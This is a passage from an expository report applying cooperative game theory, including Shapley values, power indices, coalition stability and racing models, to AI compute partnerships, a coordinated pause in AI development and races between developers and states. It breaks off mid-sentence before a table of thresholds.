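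The Community limited this problem by requiring unanimity for only some decisions. Constitutional changes and amendments to a Commission proposal always needed it. A middle power in a compute partnership could likewise ask for a veto over any decision to cut off its own access and accept weighted votes on the rest.

Even then, the veto applies only inside the partnership, so it would not raise the most C can get in the core if A and B could still leave together.

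### Who would have to agree to a pause?

*Memos for Minimal Coalitions*, a proposal posted on an internet forum, applies similar reasoning to a coordinated pause in AI deployment. A minimal coalition is a set of decision-makers who could make the pause hold if they all agreed, but not if any one of them dropped out. The post suggests two possible coalitions for a six-month pause. One is the US president and the general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, and the other is the chief executives of all the laboratories within six months of the frontier.

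The post recommends listing the people who appear in such coalitions and preparing a memo on each one, covering what they have said about AI risk, what incentives they face, whom they trust, and how new evidence might change their minds. A laboratory that discovered something alarming could then consult a memo on how to persuade, for example, Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The post suggests using the Shapley value to decide whose memo matters most, where V(S) is the expected value of the best plan achievable with the people in S on one's side.

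The ranking can be illustrated with a simplified calculation in which a pause needs the agreement of everyone in either one of the two coalitions. If five chief executives qualify, each political leader has a Shapley value of 5/14, or 36 per cent of the total, and each chief executive has 2/35, or 6 per cent. If only three laboratories are within six months of the frontier, the figures become 30 and 13 per cent. A chief executive's share more than doubles because fewer others have to agree. Nobody has a veto in either version, because the other coalition could still bring about a pause.

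Real values of V(S) would be much harder to obtain. Seven people can form 127 coalitions, and 20 can form over a million. For each coalition, someone would have to estimate which plans were open to it, how likely each plan was to hold, and how much good it would do. That requires evidence on which laboratories are close to the frontier, whether governments could compel those that refused, and whether anyone could detect a breach. Most coalitions would probably achieve nothing or differ little from one another, which would reduce the work, but the important estimates would still depend on judgement.

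The Shapley value also measures how much a person's agreement would add, not how easy it is to get, so a president who cannot be persuaded may still rank first. The calculation assumes that people join independently and in random order, but a president's decision could bring several chief executives along. The memos would contain much of the information needed to correct for this, so they may be more useful than the ranking.

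### Do the indices measure real power?

In *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) object that power indices either ignore what the parties want or account for it in ways that produce unstable and misleading results. They also argue that no index can capture the procedures for making a decision, especially the power to set the agenda. They recommend non-cooperative game theory, which models the moves available to each party.

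Both objections apply to the data centre. At a quota of 7, all three parties have an index of 1/3, because the index depends only on the weights and the quota. But if A and B always want the same thing, they win every vote and C's vote never matters. If only A can make proposals, and the others get nothing when they reject one, A can offer one of them slightly more than nothing and keep almost all of the prize.

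Holler and Widgrén (1999), in *Why Power Indices for Assessing European Union Decision-Making?*, reply that models based on preferences suit complete contracts, which settle in advance what will happen in every circumstance, while power indices suit incomplete ones. The founders of a lasting institution cannot know which questions it will face or who will govern its members in 20 years, so today's preferences are a poor basis for its voting rules.

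In their rejoinder, *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) object that their critics represent this ignorance by treating all future states of the world as equally likely, which makes the results depend on how the analyst divides up the future. Felsenthal and Machover answer this objection for Penrose's measure, because a yes-or-no vote among n parties has exactly 2ⁿ possible divisions and the analyst has no choice about how to list them. In an actual body, though, those divisions may still be far from equally likely.

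Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, find mistakes on both sides. Garrett and Tsebelis argued that Italy, Spain, Greece and Portugal would lose power by voting together, because their separate Banzhaf indices added up to more than the bloc's index, but those indices are relative. On the absolute measure, the bloc would score 0.355, while the four countries' separate scores would add up to 0.325, though Felsenthal and Machover doubt that even this sum means much. They also argue that Holler and Widgrén were wrong to think that the Shapley–Shubik index takes preferences into account.

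Felsenthal and Machover accept that a power index does not measure the current influence of known parties on a known issue. They defend it for designing voting rules and as a benchmark for studies of actual power. For those studies they favour a measure by Steunenberg, Schmidtchen and Koboldt, which gives each voter a preferred outcome and compares how close decisions come to that outcome and to the one a dummy player prefers. When the analyst assumes nothing about preferences, the results are proportional to those of Penrose's measure. Widgrén later moved in the same direction. Napel and Widgrén (2005) argue in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* that preferences are a valuable part of power analysis.

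Garrett and Tsebelis are more persuasive about current negotiations over chips or models, where the parties are few, much is known about what they want, and it matters a great deal who makes the offers. The indices are more useful for drafting the rules of an institution meant to outlast its founders' present disputes.

### When compute shares can count as votes

A share of compute counts as a vote only if a rule or a technical requirement makes it one. Felsenthal and Machover name the International Monetary Fund, the European Union and business corporations as bodies that cannot avoid weighted voting, because their members are so unequal. A data centre whose owners vote in proportion to the machines they contribute would also have weighted voting. An international council, such as the one proposed for the United States and China, would have it only if its rules assigned weights to its members'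 votes.

If states' votes were weighted by compute, the smaller states would have almost no influence. The United States has 72 per cent of AI compute, so with any quota up to that share it would win every vote alone. All other states would be dummy players, whose votes never change the result. To have any influence, they would need a second condition for passing a decision, such as the Community's minimum number of states in favour.

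The five frontier developers are more evenly matched. As an illustration only, suppose they formed a body and voted according to the compute that Epoch AI estimates each was using in December 2025:

| Developer | Share of votes | Shapley–Shubik index, simple majority | Shapley–Shubik index, 85% quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28% | 30% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 26% | 30% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 19% | 13% | 25% |
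| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 16% | 13% | 25% |
| SpaceXAI | 10% | 13% | 0% |

Under a simple majority, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can win together, and either can win with any two of the other three developers. SpaceXAI therefore has as much influence as Anthropic, despite having about half the compute. At a quota of 85 per cent, each of the four larger developers has a veto and SpaceXAI is a dummy player, as Luxembourg was.

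These indices depend heavily on the compute estimates. If Google DeepMind's compute were at the bottom of Epoch's 90 per cent range and the other figures stayed the same, its index under a simple majority would fall to 13 per cent and Anthropic's would rise to 30 per cent. The members of any real body would have to agree on how to count compute, and how often to recount it, before anyone could say who had influence in it.

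Even without a formal vote, compute can act like a voting weight if a project needs a minimum amount of it. If a training run takes 9 units, A and B can do it without C, and C is a dummy player for that run. The comparison with voting holds only if the partners can make their machines work together and extra compute adds little. In practice, more compute usually allows a larger run or an earlier finish, so C's compute would still be valuable to the others. When gains rise gradually like this, the core and the ordinary Shapley value are better tools.

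Parliaments and training runs also differ in how many coalitions can win at once. Once a majority has voted, the minority cannot pass the opposite law. But two separate coalitions can each complete a training run, as in the earlier example of a run that needs 5 units. A power index would still assign each party a number, but the number would not measure that party's control over the result, because neither coalition can stop the other.

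## Do two blocs leave a third party isolated?

C's position depends on whether A and B unite or compete. If they bargain as one party, they may be able to do without C. If they lead rival blocs and C belongs to neither, both may want C on their side. Conclusions about a united front therefore do not apply to rival blocs.

### When A and B bargain as one

In the vote over the data centre, with weights of 5, 4 and 3 and a quota of 7, each party has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/3. In 1977 the game theorist Guillermo Owen extended the Shapley value to parties that have already formed blocs. His calculation also averages over the orders in which parties could join, but it keeps only those in which the members of a bloc arrive one straight after another. Once A and B unite, C can come before or after them but not between them. That leaves four of the six orders:

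| Order of joining | Pivotal party at quota 7 |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| B, A, C | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

A and B now have 1/2 each and C has 0. C's influence had come entirely from the two orders in which it arrived between A and B. *Hedonic Games with Externalities* (Abe 2016) obtains the same figures for three equal voters.

The Owen value divides the total in two rounds, as *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) explains. The blocs first divide the total among themselves, each counting as a single player, and the members of each bloc then divide its share. In the second round, according to *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025), a member's share depends partly on what it could achieve with other blocs if its own partners stayed out. At a quota of 8, for example, A could win with C but B could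 not, so A gets a larger share of their bloc's influence than B.

| Quota | No blocs (A, B, C) | A and B united | B and C united |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 8 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 3/4, 1/4, 0 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| 9 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 10 to 12 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |

When everyone must agree, forming a bloc leaves its members worse off. The Owen value satisfies versions of Shapley's four requirements and a fifth one, that blocs which contribute equally must receive the same total. At a quota of 10, C is as necessary as the bloc of A and B, so C gets half and A and B share the other half. If A and B kept their separate vetoes, each would get a third.

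C also keeps something when A and B bargain as one if it adds to what they can earn. In the earlier example, where the pairs earn 90, 60 and 50 and all three parties earn 120, C's Shapley value was 28.3. If A and B bargain as one, the Owen value gives A 55, B 50 and C 15. C's 15 is half of the 30 it adds to the 90 that A and B can earn without it.

### Would their bloc hold together?

Hart and Kurz (1983), in *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions*, first work out what each party would get under every possible grouping of the parties, and then check whether any group would want to regroup. They use the Owen value for the first step. For the second they propose four tests, which differ in what the departing group expects the others to do. Abe (2019), in *Stable Coalition Structures*, restates them in a form that is easier to apply. A grouping fails a test if some set of parties could regroup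 so that each of them gains, under these conditions:

| Test | The departing parties must gain |
|---|---|
| α (alpha) | from one new arrangement among themselves, whatever the others do |
| β (beta) | from some new arrangement, which may differ for each response by the others |
| γ (gamma) | if the coalitions they desert break up into single parties |
| δ (delta) | if the members they leave behind stay together |

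A grouping that passes the γ or the δ test also passes α and β. At a quota of 7, the bloc of A and B passes all four. Neither could get more than 1/2 under any grouping, and C cannot break up the pair alone. The pairs AC and BC pass for the same reason, so the tests do not determine which pair will form. The grand coalition fails all four, because any two members could raise their shares from 1/3 to 1/2 by pairing off. At a quota of 10, the bloc of A and B fails even the α test. A would raise its share by leaving, from 1/4 to 1/3 if B and C stayed separate and to 1/2 if they united.

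These results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that a majority vote over a fixed prize has no stable division, because C could always offer A more than A was getting from B. Hart and Kurz rule this out by using the Owen value to set how partners divide their gains, so C cannot offer A a larger share. The bloc of A and B is stable in their model only if its members will not consider a better offer.

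A later paper by Hart and Kurz, which Abe summarises, covers small parties that unite against a large one. Suppose one party has two votes, three others have one each, and three votes win. If the small parties unite, they get 1/3 each and the large party gets nothing. One of them might then desert to the large party. If the other two stay together, the deserter could go back to them and win. Its alternative is as good as the large party's, so it gets 1/2. If the other two separate, the large party could win with either of them, but the deserter would need both, so it gets only 1/3, the same as before.

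The alliance of small parties therefore passes the γ test but fails the δ test, so it is more stable if a desertion would break it up than if the remaining members would stay together. With three small parties, an alliance between the large party and one small party passes both tests. With four or more, if the large party still needs only one of them to win, the alliance of small parties is the only grouping that passes the γ test, and no grouping passes the δ test.

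### When the blocs are rivals

Rivalry between blocs can help a party that belongs to neither. Suppose five parties have one vote each and three votes win. If they all act separately, each has a power index of 1/5. If four of them form two rival pairs, any two of the three resulting units can win together, so each unit has an index of 1/3. Each member of a pair then gets only 1/6, half as much as the party that stayed out.

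But this favourable position does not last if the pairs can recruit from each other. If one pair recruits a member of the other, all three go from 1/6 to 1/3. The independent party is harder to recruit because it already has 1/3 and would gain nothing by joining. Once three of the others have united, the independent party's index falls to 0. According to Abe, Hart and Kurz found that with five equal voters, only groupings with a coalition of exactly three pass any of the four tests, and these pass all four.

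### Which partner would each party choose?

The political scientist William Riker argued in 1962 that coalitions grow only as large as their members think they need to win, because an unnecessary partner takes a share of the prize and contributes nothing. His size principle applies when the winners gain exactly what the losers lose, partners can compensate one another, and everyone knows how much weight each party carries. Parties that are unsure of the weights may add a partner as insurance.

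If A, B and C have weights of 5, 4 and 3 and a coalition needs 7 to win, Riker's size principle excludes the coalition of all three. Each pair needs both its members to win, so the number of members does not distinguish between the pairs. Their total weight does, since B and C have exactly 7, while A and C have 8 and A and B have 9. The principle is less useful for a joint project in which the third party adds to the total, because the others can then include it without being worse off.

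In 1956 the sociologist Theodore Caplow considered groups of three whose members want to control one another. According to Shenoy (1978), in *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games*, Caplow assumed that a stronger member can control a weaker one and tries to do so, that members prefer controlling two others to controlling one, and that partners add their strengths. He also assumed that if one member tries to force a weaker one into an unfavourable coalition, the others form a coalition against it.

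Caplow's predictions for the possible distributions of strength are:

| Distribution of strength | Example | Predicted coalition |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1, 1, 1 | Any pair |
| One strong party, weaker than two equal others combined | 3, 2, 2 | The two weaker parties |
| Two equally strong parties and a weak one | 2, 2, 1 | The weak party with either strong one |
| All different, none as strong as the other two combined | 5, 4, 3 | The weakest party with either other |
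| Strongest party equal to the other two combined | 3, 2, 1 | The strongest party with either other |
| Strongest party stronger than the other two combined | 4, 2, 1 | None |

At strengths of 5, 4 and 3, C belongs to both predicted coalitions because of how many others each party would control. Shenoy assumes that members of a winning coalition control everyone outside it and that stronger members also control weaker ones inside. If A and B unite, A controls both others, B controls only C, and C controls nobody. If B joins C instead, B controls both others and C controls A. B and C both gain from the change, so A and B cannot stay together. C controls one other party whether it joins A or B, and Caplow leaves C's choice open.

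A weak third party is in an even better position when the other two are equally strong rivals. Neither rival would gain control over the other by uniting with it, but either could defeat the other with the weak party's help. The prediction reverses if one party is stronger than the other two combined, because it needs no partner and the third party cannot change the outcome. On shares of compute alone, the United States would be stronger than China and any third state combined.

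Gamson, another sociologist, proposed a theory in 1961 that settles C's choice. He assumed that partners expect to divide the prize in proportion to the resources they bring, so each party prefers the winning coalition in which its own resources make up the largest share. Applied to computing time worth 120, this gives:

| Coalition | A receives | B receives | C receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0 |
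| A and C | 75 | 0 | 45 |
| B and C | 0 | 68.6 | 51.4 |
| All three | 50 | 40 | 30 |

A would like to join C, but B and C both do best with each other. Together they form the smallest winning coalition, with the fewest units above the quota, and A, the strongest party, gets nothing. If the quota rises to 8, B and C can no longer win, and the smallest winning coalition is A and C. If it rises to 9, A and B are the only winning pair and C is left out.

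Gamson's prediction depends on the proportional rule. If A would accept less than its proportional share, it could offer C 60 and keep 60, and C would prefer this to the 51.4 it gets from B. Gamson aimed to describe how people actually form coalitions, and he judged that the game theory of his day offered no basis for such a description. He reported that his theory was consistent with Caplow's and with experiments by Vinacke and Arkoff. Compute contracts do not require a proportional split, so A's strength would hurt it less if it bargained flexibly.

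### Can a party that nobody needs survive?

In the models so far, the losers keep their own resources and miss out only on the prize. *System stability and the balance of power* (Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, 1989) presents a balance-of-power model in which the winners can also take the losers' resources. A coalition wins if it has more than half of all resources. States want more resources, but *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986) assumes that their leaders temper this desire with the goal of survival.

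A state is essential if it is not a dummy player. An essential state can resist absorption because another state has a use for it. For example, suppose states A, B and C have 5, 4 and 3 units of resources, and A and B threaten to divide C's. C can give 1 unit to A, making the distribution 6, 4 and 2 and leaving A with exactly half the total. If A gained any more by attacking C, it could absorb B as well, so B has good reason not to join the attack. C loses a third of its resources but keeps its independence.

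*Balance of Power and System Stability* calls a system stable when every state can guarantee its own existence, and resource stable when every state can also keep what it has. C survives by making the transfer, but it gives up some of its resources. A small developer that survives by handing a large partner much of its compute or equity would be in a similar position.

An inessential state has nothing comparable to offer. Suppose four states have 3, 3, 3 and 1 units. Any two of the larger states have 6 of the 10 units and can win with or without the smallest, so it cannot help the third resist an attack. Its single unit is also too little to bring any of them up to half. Two larger states can absorb it without endangering themselves.

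With only three parties, however, a small party is hard to do without. If none of them has half the resources, any two together have more than half. A state with 2 per cent is then as essential as either of two rivals with 49 per cent each. By the same test, each of the five frontier developers would be essential to some simple majority, since each had a positive index in the earlier calculation. Among states, the United States already has more than half the compute, so in this model no other state could count on the balance of power to protect it.

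Chips in a foreign country are harder to take over than this comparison implies, and compute is only one resource that decides conflicts between states. The protection also depends on strong assumptions about how far ahead states calculate. In *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) later dropped the assumption that an outside party enforces agreements, and still found conditions under which a balance of power protects every state. They present this as proof that such a world is possible, and compare it to the frictionless planes of physics.

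### Does rivalry give a third party influence?

In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) argues that some middle powers gain influence from the rivalry between the United States and China. She calls them technological swing states, which have technical capacity and room for manoeuvre but cannot impose rules on everyone else. She bases her argument on qualitative case studies of South Korea, Singapore and India.

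Third parties have some influence because neither rival government can reliably check what the other claims about its AI. Even access to a model's weights may not reveal why it behaves as it does. A country with respected auditors and certification schemes can therefore make agreements possible that the rivals could not reach by themselves. In the three-party example, A and B might earn 90 from a deal they cannot verify and 120 from one that C certifies. C could then get up to 30, but it would get nothing if another country could do the same work for less.

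Tran's three countries use their positions differently. South Korea delays commitments and keeps ties to both sides. Singapore cooperates with each power on particular tasks, and its cables and data centres make its standards important to companies across South-East Asia. India tries to change the terms of the discussion. At the 2023 G20 summit in New Delhi, it put development and inclusion at the centre of talks on AI.

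South Korea is the best test of whether rivalry brings material gains. It is the world's second-largest producer of semiconductors and makes over 60 per cent of memory chips. In 2024 more than half its semiconductor exports went to China, and its factories in China depended on American equipment. After the United States restricted exports of chips and chipmaking equipment in 2022, Samsung and SK Hynix obtained waivers that let them keep supplying their Chinese plants without a licence for each shipment.

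Tran attributes this to a balance of risks. If Washington is too strict, it may push South Korea towards China, and if it is too lenient, it weakens the controls. But the waivers could also reflect a simpler American interest in keeping memory production running. South Korea's threat to switch sides seems to have been weak. When the Trump administration signalled in mid-2025 that it might revoke the waivers, South Korea relied on its standing as a trusted American partner and invested in its own models rather than moving closer to China.

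The evidence for Singapore and India mostly concerns standards, forums and diplomatic language. Influence over these may be valuable, but it does not show that either country could obtain chips or models on better terms because of the rivalry. Tran also selected three countries that already had considerable influence. Without cases of countries that tried to mediate and failed, it is impossible to tell how much the rivalry contributed and how much the three countries' own industries and institutions did. She acknowledges that her cases are selective and that she does not offer a full causal theory.

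Rivalry between two blocs makes a third party more useful to each, but it also gives each bloc more reason to punish the third party for dealing with the other. The net effect depends on whether the third party can survive the punishment.

### Conditions for isolation

C has little to bargain with when neither bloc needs it to reach the threshold, it cannot credibly switch sides, and the blocs would rather make a deal with each other than bid against each other for C.

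The size of the project determines whether either bloc needs C. Suppose A and B have 5 and 4 units, C has 3, and each bloc wants to carry out its own training run:

| Units a run requires | Who needs C? |
|---|---|
| 4 | Neither A nor B |
| 5 | B only |
| 6 or 7 | Both |
| 8 | A only, since C is not enough to help B |
| 9 | Neither, since only A and B together have enough |
| 10 to 12 | A and B, which also need each other |

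C is in the strongest position when the required compute is 6 or 7 units, because both rivals need it and either could succeed with it. If the requirement is 8, C can deal only with A. If it is 5, A does not need C but may still pay it to stay away from B. C could therefore lose influence if the requirement fell or rose, even if its own resources stayed the same.

C's ability to switch partners determines how much the rivals must offer it. Suppose A and B refuse to work together, A and C can earn 60, and B and C can earn 50. Only one of these pairs can form. A has to offer C at least 50 to keep it away from B, so C gets between 50 and 60 in the core. The hostility between A and B greatly helps C, whose range was only 0 to 30 when all three could cooperate and earn 120.

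Now suppose that C would lose 40 by switching to B, because A would cut off C's chips and model access. B and C would have only 10 left to share, and A could keep C by offering it 10. If C would lose 50 or more by switching, it would have no guaranteed minimum. Threatening to switch would not help if A knew how much C would lose.

Finally, A and B might settle their differences. Suppose C adds nothing to what they can earn together. For a stable agreement that leaves C with nothing, A must receive at least the 60 it could earn with C, and B at least the 50 it could earn with C, so their deal must be worth at least 110. If it is worth only 90, C can still tempt one of them away. But if C would lose 40 by switching to B, B could earn only 10 with C. A and B would then need only 70 between them, and a deal worth 90 would be enough to leave C with nothing.

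## What if outsiders gain or lose from the coalition?

The examples so far give each coalition a single value, v(S). This is rarely realistic for AI developers. If A and B pool their compute to build a better model, C may lose customers. If A and B agree to slow down, C may catch up, or benefit from a lower risk of disaster without slowing down itself. Economists call these side effects externalities.

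### From one value to several

*N‐person games in partition function form* (Thrall and Lucas, 1963) generalised cooperative game theory to cover these cases. A partition places every party in exactly one group, which may contain a single party. The partition function V(S, π) gives the value of coalition S when the parties form partition π. Three parties have five possible partitions and need ten values instead of seven, because each party alone has one value when the other two are separate and another when they are together. For the five frontier developers, the number of values rises from 31 to 151.

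An externality is positive if a coalition gains when two groups outside it merge, and negative if it loses, according to *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (2026). Both kinds fit into the invented example. As before, the pairs earn 90, 60 and 50, all three parties earn 120 together, and each earns 0 if all three are separate. Suppose that A and B still get 0 if they stay out of a deal, but C's position depends on what they do:

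| A and B | C's earnings alone |
|---|---|
| Stay separate | 0 |
| Pool their compute to move faster | −10 |
| Agree to slow down | 40 |

A and B earn 90 together in either kind of deal, so v(AB) is the same whether their bloc harms C or helps it.

### What would the others do after a departure?

Before C leaves an agreement among all three, it has to predict whether A and B will stay together. Three versions of the core follow Hart and Kurz's tests of the same names. When a coalition leaves, the remaining players split up in the γ-core and stay together in the δ-core. In the α-core, a coalition leaves only if it would gain no matter what the remaining players did.

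If two parties leave together, the third can only act alone, so these predictions matter only when a single party leaves. C's possible payments in each version are:

| A and B's joint plan | γ-core | δ-core | α-core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move faster | 0 to 30 | −10 to 30 | −10 to 30 |
| Slow down | 0 to 30 | No stable division | 0 to 30 |

If A and B plan to move faster, C would lose 10 by staying out, so it might give up as much as 10 to join them. If they plan to slow down and would go ahead without C, it can get 40 by staying out but still at most 30 by joining. Whether the core is empty therefore depends entirely on what C expects A and B to do.

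Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Concurrent Games*, object that the α-core counts reactions that the remaining players would never rationally choose. They propose a version that ignores reactions that would leave those players worse off than before. The γ-core has a similar weakness in the example. A and B would lose 90 by splitting, so C has little reason to fear that they will.

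C may also be unsure how A and B would react if it left. *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* lets a departing coalition assign a probability to each possible reaction. If C thinks A and B will slow down together with probability p and split up otherwise, it expects 40p from leaving. A stable division exists if p is at most 75 per cent.

The same difference appears in ordinary markets, where a cartel that restricts output also raises the prices that firms outside it receive. *Cooperative oligopoly games* (2011) shows that the γ-core is not empty in a market where firms choose how much to produce. Suppose three identical firms could earn 36 by acting as one. Under the paper's formula, a firm that leaves earns 9 if the other two compete with each other. If they stay together, the market has two equal competitors, and the firm that left earns 16. An equal share of the 36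 is 12, so a firm gains by leaving only if the other two stay together. *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* (2024) finds a similar pattern in a model of firms with different production costs. The γ-core is never empty, while the δ-core is empty if there are very many firms, or if there are more than two and their costs are nearly equal.

### Why full cooperation may fail

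The economist Eric Maskin's 2003 presidential address to the Econometric Society was about cooperation with externalities. His paper *How can cooperative game theory be made more relevant to economics* describes three players who can produce a public good, which benefits people whether or not they contribute. The three possible pairs earn 12, 13 and 14, and all three players together earn 24. A player produces nothing alone, but gets 9 for free if the other two form a coalition.

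Maskin argues that we should not expect the grand coalition to form, even though it produces the most. Each player could get 9 by staying out, so each could insist on 9 to join. Those demands total 27, which is 3 more than the players have to share. The coalition could meet any one of the demands but not all three, whereas in the earlier example C's demand alone was more than its partners could meet. If a departure made the other two players split up, a player who left would get nothing, and an equal division of 8 each would be stable.

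The remaining two could invite the absent player back. The two earn 12 on their own and all three earn 24 together, so the two could give the absent player 9 and still have 15. But at least one of them would then get no more than 7.5, and would have done better by holding out itself. Each player therefore wants to be the last to join, so the talks may stall even though everyone knows that full cooperation would earn more.

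*Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) models both bargaining inside each coalition and competition between coalitions. Members choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get alone, provided that no subgroup could do better by leaving. In the original example without externalities, A and B get 45 each and C gets 30 if all three have equal weight. C's 30 is the most that A and B would accept, and slightly more than its Shapley value of 28.3.

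### How many parties would join a slowdown?

Free riding is a familiar problem in climate policy, where a country benefits from other countries' emission cuts without making any itself. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on environmental treaties. Much of this research uses two tests that d'Aspremont and colleagues proposed for cartels in 1983. An agreement is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. Both tests apply to one party at a time, whereas the core also covers groups.

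Suppose ten developers could slow down. Each one that does so pays a cost of 1 and gives all ten, including itself, a safety benefit of 0.4. No developer would slow down alone, because it would lose 0.6. Two developers acting together would lose 0.2 each, but three would gain 0.2 each. If the members decide together and everyone else decides alone, the results are:

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | What would a member get by leaving? |
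|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0, because the other two would stop |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.0 | – | 3.6 |

A coalition of three developers is stable. A fourth would get 0.6 by joining and 1.2 by staying out, so it stays out. The ten developers then gain 9 in total, compared with 30 if all of them slowed down.

Real treaties have more complicated costs and benefits, but the models produce similar numbers. According to Grabisch and colleagues, the founding studies of 1993 and 1994 found that typically only two or three countries would join without extra incentives. A later study put the maximum at four, however many countries there were, for the cost and benefit functions economists use most often. Larger coalitions can be stable when countries differ, but mainly if they include countries that contribute little to the common good. Similarly, a pause signed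 by many developers far behind the frontier might be stable but change very little.

These results assume that a party considering departure expects the others to stay. Some researchers assume instead that it anticipates whether others would follow. In the example, a member of a group of four or five still gains by leaving. But if one developer left a group of six, others would follow until three remained, and the first to leave would get 1.2 instead of the 1.4 it had as a member, so it stays. By the same reasoning, a group of nine can hold together, but groups of seven, eight or ten cannot. If any departure would end the whole agreement, as in the γ-core, all ten can stay together, because each gets 3.0 as a member and would get nothing if it left. The number of members an agreement can keep depends on these expectations as much as on the costs of slowing down.

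### Benefits for members only

Members can make joining more attractive by offering a benefit that outsiders do not get, such as access to the other members' best models. Joining lowers a developer's payoff by 1, but the developer regains 0.4 through its own contribution to safety, for a net loss of 0.6. A members-only benefit above 0.6 therefore makes joining better than staying out at every group size.

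The value of members' access depends on what outsiders can get elsewhere. Suppose membership gives access worth 0.8, but a model with published weights gives outsiders 0.3 of that value for free. Only 0.5 then depends on membership, and the agreement shrinks back to three members. Members also have to be willing to refuse paying customers, and to let a new member use technology that may make it a stronger competitor. If sharing access with another developer harmed the members more than its restraint helped them, they would not want that developer to join.

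In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a similar arrangement for climate policy, called a climate club. Its members would agree on a common carbon price and charge a tariff on imports from non-members. In the example, a tariff that reduced each outsider's payoff by 0.6 would affect its decision as much as a benefit worth 0.6 to each member. But members collect revenue from a tariff, while they lose sales by withholding model access, so they may find the tariff easier to keep up.

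Exit costs work in much the same way. Grabisch and colleagues find that making a country pay to leave can produce a larger stable coalition, and they note that Canada left the Kyoto Protocol and the United States left the Paris Agreement. In the slowdown example, an exit fee of 0.6 would keep existing members in but would not persuade anyone to join, and a new member would also have to consider that it might pay the fee later. All these incentives work only if members can check who has slowed down.

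### When would two rivals pace themselves?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-maximising firms would slow down without government intervention.

Each firm in the model can see its rival's progress and chooses a development speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. Its profit is e^(αx − βy), where x is its own capability and y is its rival's. Since α is greater than β, both profits rise when the firms advance together. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger unless a firm passes the threshold. A disaster can then occur that permanently ends both firms' profits, and the risk does not fall as the firm moves further past the threshold.

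If the firms are level on the threshold, they can pace themselves by advancing at speed g. If one is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader may slow down or pause to let it. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the risk in an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold exactly as valuable as it is in the model. They then look for equilibria, in which neither firm can gain by changing its own strategy:

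| Effective hazard | Equilibrium | Range if α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two limits | Racing and pacing are both possible | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not constant racing | Above 1 |

The lower limit exists because only the leading firm's capability determines the risk. If the firms start with equal capability and one of them races, it faces the same danger whether or not the other races, and it earns at least as much as it would if both raced. Each firm can therefore guarantee itself at least the value of a race, and will not accept pacing that is worth less.

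Between the limits, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can achieve it alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. If the firms start level, pacing is worth 0.4 per unit of initial profit and racing 0.345. But a firm that starts slightly ahead of a rival committed to racing gets 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 if it races at once. Above the upper limit, the danger is so great that a leader gains from slowing down briefly, even against a rival that always races.

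Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. If the hazard does not depend on how far the leader exceeds the threshold, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the two limits in the table to 0.1 and 0.2. Patience also helps when the hazard grows with that distance, because patient firms care more about the dangers that come later in a race. But Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard rises steadily with distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

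Secrecy makes pacing harder. In an extension of the model, rivals learn about a firm's progress only when it deploys a model, after a fixed delay. The firms pace themselves because any discovered departure would start a permanent race. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival notices and keep that lead afterwards. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that a firm gains by cheating if the delay exceeds about 0.61, where 1 is the time a firm at full speed needs to raise its capability by one unit. They suggest that independent evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

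The model includes only two firms, A and B, and adding a third could change the results. If A and B paced themselves, C could race to catch up without adding any risk at first. If C then passed the safety threshold, A and B would share the danger however carefully they behaved. A pact between two leaders is therefore most useful when no other developer can soon catch up, or when they can bring the next one into the pact.

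### Would two states agree to a pause?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) apply a simpler model to two states that could race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant fields. Each state either races or pauses. There is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the winner raced, a figure the preprint bases on surveys of AI researchers, and no chance if the winner paused. Against a state that has paused, a state is more likely to win if it races.

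The main variable is C, the cost of a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win. (It has nothing to do with party C.) The model also includes the size of the winner's advantage, the gap in capability between the states, and uncertainty about the technology. For two evenly matched states, the formulas give these thresholds:

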